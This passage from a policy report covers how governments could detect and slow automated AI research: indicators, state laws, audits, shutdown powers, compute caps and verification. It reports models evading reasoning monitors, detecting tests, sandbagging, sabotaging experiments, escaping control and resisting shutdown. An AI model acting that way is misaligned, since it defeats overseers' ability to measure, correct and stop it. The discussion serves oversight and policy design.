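Companies also measure themselves, and a company that reports its own failures has a reason to count them narrowly. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but made only 27 cases public. No court has ruled on the allegation, and the two figures may count different things.

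Better models are also harder to measure accurately. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it is also better at getting past monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model deliberately did badly on research tasks, a company could believe that a threshold had not been crossed when it had. Measures of real work, such as how quickly algorithmic efficiency is improving, are harder for a model to distort than test scores.

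The other common failure is revising a threshold or its consequences as a company gets close to it. Nine months before Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold, it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, when Astra was close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. A company can have good reasons for such changes. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not define safeguards for the Critical level, so OpenAI had to write them before a model at that level could go any further.

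But a company that can change the rule at the last moment has not really committed itself. It could reduce the problem by applying the old rule to any model already in training and having an outside evaluator publish an opinion on each change before it takes effect. Neither step would stop a company determined to go ahead. Pachocki expects voluntary policies may eventually have to become mandatory standards, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved.

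## Preparing government action in advance

A government that starts writing rules when an intelligence explosion begins will probably finish too late. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to design and authorize measures beforehand, and to activate them as evidence comes in. Suppose a government takes three months to notice a problem, 36 months to agree on a response, authorize it and hire staff, and one month to enforce it. Completing the 36-month stage in advance cuts the total from 40 months to four. But if AI were progressing ten times as fast as before, those four months would still bring more than three years of progress at the former pace, most of it before anyone had noticed the problem.

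Chan and colleagues sensibly recommend that governments first find out what automated research companies are doing, then develop ways to constrain an explosion in AI capabilities, and then prepare to adapt to its effects. Acting early also has drawbacks, because officials have to write rules for systems that don't exist yet, and a standing emergency power can be misused.

### Indicators a regulator would need

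*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over research, how fast AI is improving and whether people can still oversee the work. It suggests reporting four of them confidentially to governments. The table also includes a fifth indicator from the paper, compute efficiency, because it tracks progress directly.

| Indicator | What a rise could mean | How it could mislead |
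|---|---|---|
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as which training runs to start | People are giving up control of the research | It relies on what staff say |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research, such as sabotaging an experiment | The research needs closer oversight | Better detection also raises the count |
| Share of computing that runs AI for internal research | AI is doing more of the research | Companies can relabel the work |
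| Compute as a share of research spending | AI is replacing staff | Higher chip prices have the same effect |
| Yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given test score | AI progress is speeding up | New staff or better data may be the cause |

For example, a company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff has a compute share of 80%. If chip prices double and the company buys the same number of chips, the share rises to 89%, even though AI does no more of the research than before.

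The other nine indicators are harder to collect or less urgent for governments. They include staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, defect rates in AI-generated work, and lists of what AI may do without approval. Chan, Padarath and colleagues stress that the indicators work best together. If AI is making more of the important decisions and its work also contains more defects, that is much more worrying than either change alone.

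Companies may resist publishing these figures, so governments could collect them confidentially and release only industry-wide totals. However, totals can hide a large increase at one company. If five companies of equal size each use 10% of their compute for automated research, and one of them raises its share to 50%, the industry-wide share rises only to 18%. The regulator would need to see each company's figures even if the public doesn't.

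Chan and colleagues also suggest placing outside supervisors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and large banks. The strictest requirements would apply only to companies whose systems are among the most capable at AI research or exceed a set level of that ability. When evidence is weak, the safest measures are those that show governments what companies are doing, because an unnecessary report wastes only some staff time, whereas pausing development without need could delay a useful medicine.

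### What current laws require on internal use

Several laws already cover a company's use of its own models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main ones as they stood in January 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | A high-level safety framework; detailed reports only for models placed on the market |
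| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The code requires reports of serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |
| Does the developer have to register? | No | Yes, every two years | Not covered in the comparison |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on critical safety risks | No | Not covered in the comparison |

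New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in October. Illinois has a similar law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Kwon and Casper find that all these rules could let internal systems escape oversight. The two state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper read the EU Act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, though nobody has tested the key boundaries.

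The rules also depend on a system staying the same between reviews. A company could assess a research agent in January, then train it further and give it new tools every day in February. If the company judged each change too small to report, the regulator would not learn of the changes until the next quarterly summary.

Even then, the regulator would receive a summary of the risks but not the test results behind it. Neither state law includes a way to check the summary independently. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself, but they would first have to know that the company had such a model.

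Legislators chose to leave some of these gaps. They narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust parts of the law by regulation. They also raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. California is now trying to bring back audits and start them before 2030.

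### Audits and conditions on further development

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could allow a company to continue developing or deploying research systems only if it meets conditions such as monitoring its automated research properly, consulting more widely, or limiting how much capabilities grow over a given period.

Tying reviews to progress would also solve the problem with quarterly reports. Suppose a company needed an outside review for every 7 points its models gained on Epoch AI's index, which is about what tripling the training compute adds. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, it would need a review every six months. If progress became ten times as fast, it would need one every 18 days. Reviews that took 12 weeks, as METR's did at Anthropic, would then limit how fast the company could advance. That would give everyone time to check the models but also delay any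 benefits, and the company would have a strong reason to choose quick and lenient reviewers.

California has made the most detailed proposal of this kind. A report by its Government Operations Agency, published on 16 November 2026, recommends that the state set minimum safety standards and that licensed outside evaluators check companies throughout training and deployment. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would have to prove that they comply, and if they could not, a court could forbid further development until they did. Wiblin presents a podcast and campaigns for the plan, so his account of its contents is more useful than his judgement of its merits.

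Evaluators who depend on companies for work may hesitate to criticise them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The agency's report suggests that the state could assign evaluators instead of letting companies hire them, and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence. This would help, but it would not increase the number of qualified evaluators, and Wiblin says there are not yet enough to audit every laboratory in depth.

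### Pausing or capping automated research

A regulator could also pause specific research workloads at a data centre. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, data-centre operators and AI companies develop options for doing this. Such a pause could halt a company's AI research while hospitals and other customers kept using its models. Someone would first have to label the workloads and test that each can be stopped separately.

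UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, under the proposal, officials could order a shutdown only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

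Companies would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. But the state's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to shut down, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The power to shut down a model is therefore most useful before the model leaves the company's own systems.

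Acceleration alone might not justify a shutdown, because a company's research could be running at ten times its former pace without any incident that made a catastrophe look imminent. For that case, the report proposes giving the government power to cap the share of compute a company devotes to AI doing AI research. Companies would have to report every quarter how they divide their compute.

A company could comply with a cap on the share of its chips used to run AI researchers and still greatly increase their number. If its stock of chips grew 3.3-fold in a year and better software let each chip run three times as many AI researchers, the company could stay at a cap of 20% and end the year with about ten times as many. A limit on the amount of computing would remove the growth from new chips, but not the growth from software.

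The definition of recursive self-improvement matters as much as the number. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes it as AI designing its own successor without human input. A law with that definition would not cover Anthropic's current research, because people still lead it. A broader definition would also cover AI that does safety research. Exempting safety research would be sensible, but companies could then hide other work by labeling it as safety research.

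Any power to slow one company can help its competitors. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to hold back every developer except a favourite. In California, the attorney general sued OpenAI in the same week that the governor, who is widely expected to run for president, published the shutdown proposal. This shows why a company would want protection from favouritism, though it is not evidence of any. Abuse would be harder if fixed criteria applied to every company, companies had quick access to a court, and more than one official had to approve an order.

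A pause also does harm by postponing any medical advances that the research would have brought, and the faster the research is going, the more advances it postpones. The harm from a mistaken pause is therefore greatest when the danger of not pausing is also greatest.

### Verifying an agreement between rivals

A government that slows its own companies will worry about foreign ones, just as each company worries about its competitors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how countries could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that companies had described their declared work accurately and had not left out any work or data centres.

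Suppose a data centre runs all 10,000 of its chips for 90 days, a total of 900,000 chip-days. The company declares 600,000 chip-days for a training run and 200,000 for serving customers. Power meters could show that the chips were busy the whole time, so inspectors would ask about the undeclared 100,000.

Checking compliance with a cap on automated research is harder, because power readings don't show whether chips are running experiments or serving customers. Inspectors would need records of what the chips computed, preferably without revealing the company's secrets.

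Baker and colleagues identify six ways to verify compliance, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Some versions are common, but severe security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | Could fit existing chips, but need better devices and ways to analyse the data |
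| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measured activity with declared work and rerun parts of it | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain and inspectors need trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready to set up, though nobody knows how well they would work |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Simple, with precedents, but people may lie successfully |
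| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence themselves | Has precedents, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think someone could probably evade the technical layers until research on them has made substantial progress. An agreement in 2027 would therefore depend mostly on people to detect violations. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 40% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 78% of the time. But their chances would not be fully independent, because a company could weaken all three at once by giving a secret project to a few loyal employees.

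Inspections could also leak a company's models or give a government too much control over AI. Baker and colleagues would restrict checks to very large amounts of computing and use methods that keep data confidential. They also point out that verifying compliance with a limit doesn't show that the limit improves safety.

The United States and China have started with a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which need much less trust. Axios reported in September that Washington had announced both, with the next exchange due by November. Chan and colleagues recommend sharing incidents to build confidence. Sharing them could prevent one country from mistaking an escaped agent for an attack, but it would not stop either country from speeding up its research. Neither country announced a limit that inspectors could check.

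Chan and colleagues fear that a country might act pre-emptively if it expected a rival to turn an intelligence explosion into a decisive military lead. They suggest that governments decide in advance whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research. Stating their position clearly could prevent a miscalculation, but a threat that nobody can check or carry out safely could itself cause a conflict.

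### Emergency plans and AI in government

Even a government with good information and legal powers will need to cope with some effects of an explosion. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for sudden job losses, international instability and loss of control over AI. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to a public inbox. A plan should name an official on duty and a deputy to receive such reports.

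Exercises are an inexpensive way to find gaps in a government's plans. In one exercise, officials might receive a message on a Friday evening that an AI company's progress has tripled, along with incomplete test results and a denial from the company. They would then have to find out who may demand more data, who can order a pause and whether a judge is available. The exercise would test the procedure, but not whether the scenario was realistic.

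Governments that use AI to respond faster will need safeguards. A state that automates its main functions needs the cooperation of fewer people, which removes an obstacle to an illegal seizure of power. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI to follow the law and giving citizens and civil society AI good enough to detect and challenge abuses. Legislatures and courts should also have capable AI, so that the executive is not the only branch with it.

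Some defences are useful however fast AI improves. Better medical countermeasures would help against natural epidemics as well as AI-designed viruses. Governments could direct research towards safety or neglected diseases with prizes, tax incentives, free compute or advance promises to buy a product once it exists. These measures are the easiest to justify if forecasts of an intelligence explosion turn out to be wrong.

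### What governments had in place by late 2026

The American federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could stop cooperating when an audit became inconvenient. The accord could still get auditors into companies sooner than a law would.

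The EU has binding powers, and the Commission made early use of them when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. California legislation signed in September set up a register of AI auditors and a framework for licensing independent evaluators. The shutdown power and the cap are still recommendations.

According to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Governor Gavin Newsom said on 23 November that he had drafted bills and wanted legislators to pass them within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, supports the plan in general, but Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap when he welcomed the plan. The cap, which deals most directly with an intelligence explosion, may therefore be the easiest part to drop.

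The date on which a law takes effect could matter as much as its contents. Wiblin sets out three possibilities:

- An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.
- A law passed in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended.
- An urgency law would take effect on the day the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses.

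If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, an ordinary California law would come too late. The legislature could instead pass an urgency law, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, but needing so many votes could force them to weaken the law. Companies could also challenge it in court, arguing that it restricts free speech, regulates business outside California or lets officials shut down a model without due process.

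### A worked trigger plan

A plan that officials can use quickly has to specify what they will measure, who confirms the result and what happens next. The levels below are illustrative. "Normal pace" means the rate at which the company's models improved in 2024 and 2025.

| Indicator and level | Who confirms it | Action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over six months, the company's models improve at 1.5 times their normal pace | One licensed evaluator, within two weeks | Monthly reports on the five indicators above, and evaluators inside the company | One year |
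| Over six months, the models improve at 3 times their normal pace | Two evaluators chosen by the state, within two weeks | The company may not increase the computing it uses for automated research | 90 days, which a court can renew |
| A research model escapes its restrictions and the company can't prove within 48 hours that it has contained the model | One evaluator and the state's emergency office, within 24 hours | A pause in automated research, while services to customers continue | 14 days, which a court can renew |

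Anthropic would already have to report every month if METR's estimate of 1.9 is correct, but not if Ord's lower figure of 1.4 is. The evidence is too uncertain to settle the question, so the action at that level should be mild. A freeze on computing needs stronger evidence because a mistake would do much more harm.

Measuring progress over six months slows the plan, because the average includes earlier, slower months. In the 17-month example, when the six-month average reaches three times the starting pace, progress is already running at five times that pace. After two more weeks for confirmation, it is running at 5.7 times. A three-month average would reach three times when progress is running at 3.8 times, but one unusually good model could then cause a false alarm.

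A company could also influence the result by choosing which internal tests to run and how to label its computing, and its models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A company catching up with its rivals could trigger a freeze even though the frontier has not moved, and the freeze would protect the leader. Officials could avoid this by applying the computing limit only to companies close to the frontier.

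Two weeks is realistic only if the evaluators already have access and know the company's data, so the plan depends on them starting work at the 1.5 level. Officials might also hesitate to act against a large employer. The law could make the action automatic once the evaluators confirm the result, and require the governor to publish reasons for cancelling it. That would reduce the risk of inaction but increase the harm from a measurement error.

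The limits apply only within the law's jurisdiction. A company might move automated research to a data centre in another country, or a foreign competitor might continue its own research. As with voluntary slowdowns, this is a weak objection to a 14-day pause that contains a dangerous model. But a government that wants to slow research for longer will need agreement from other countries and a way to check that they comply.
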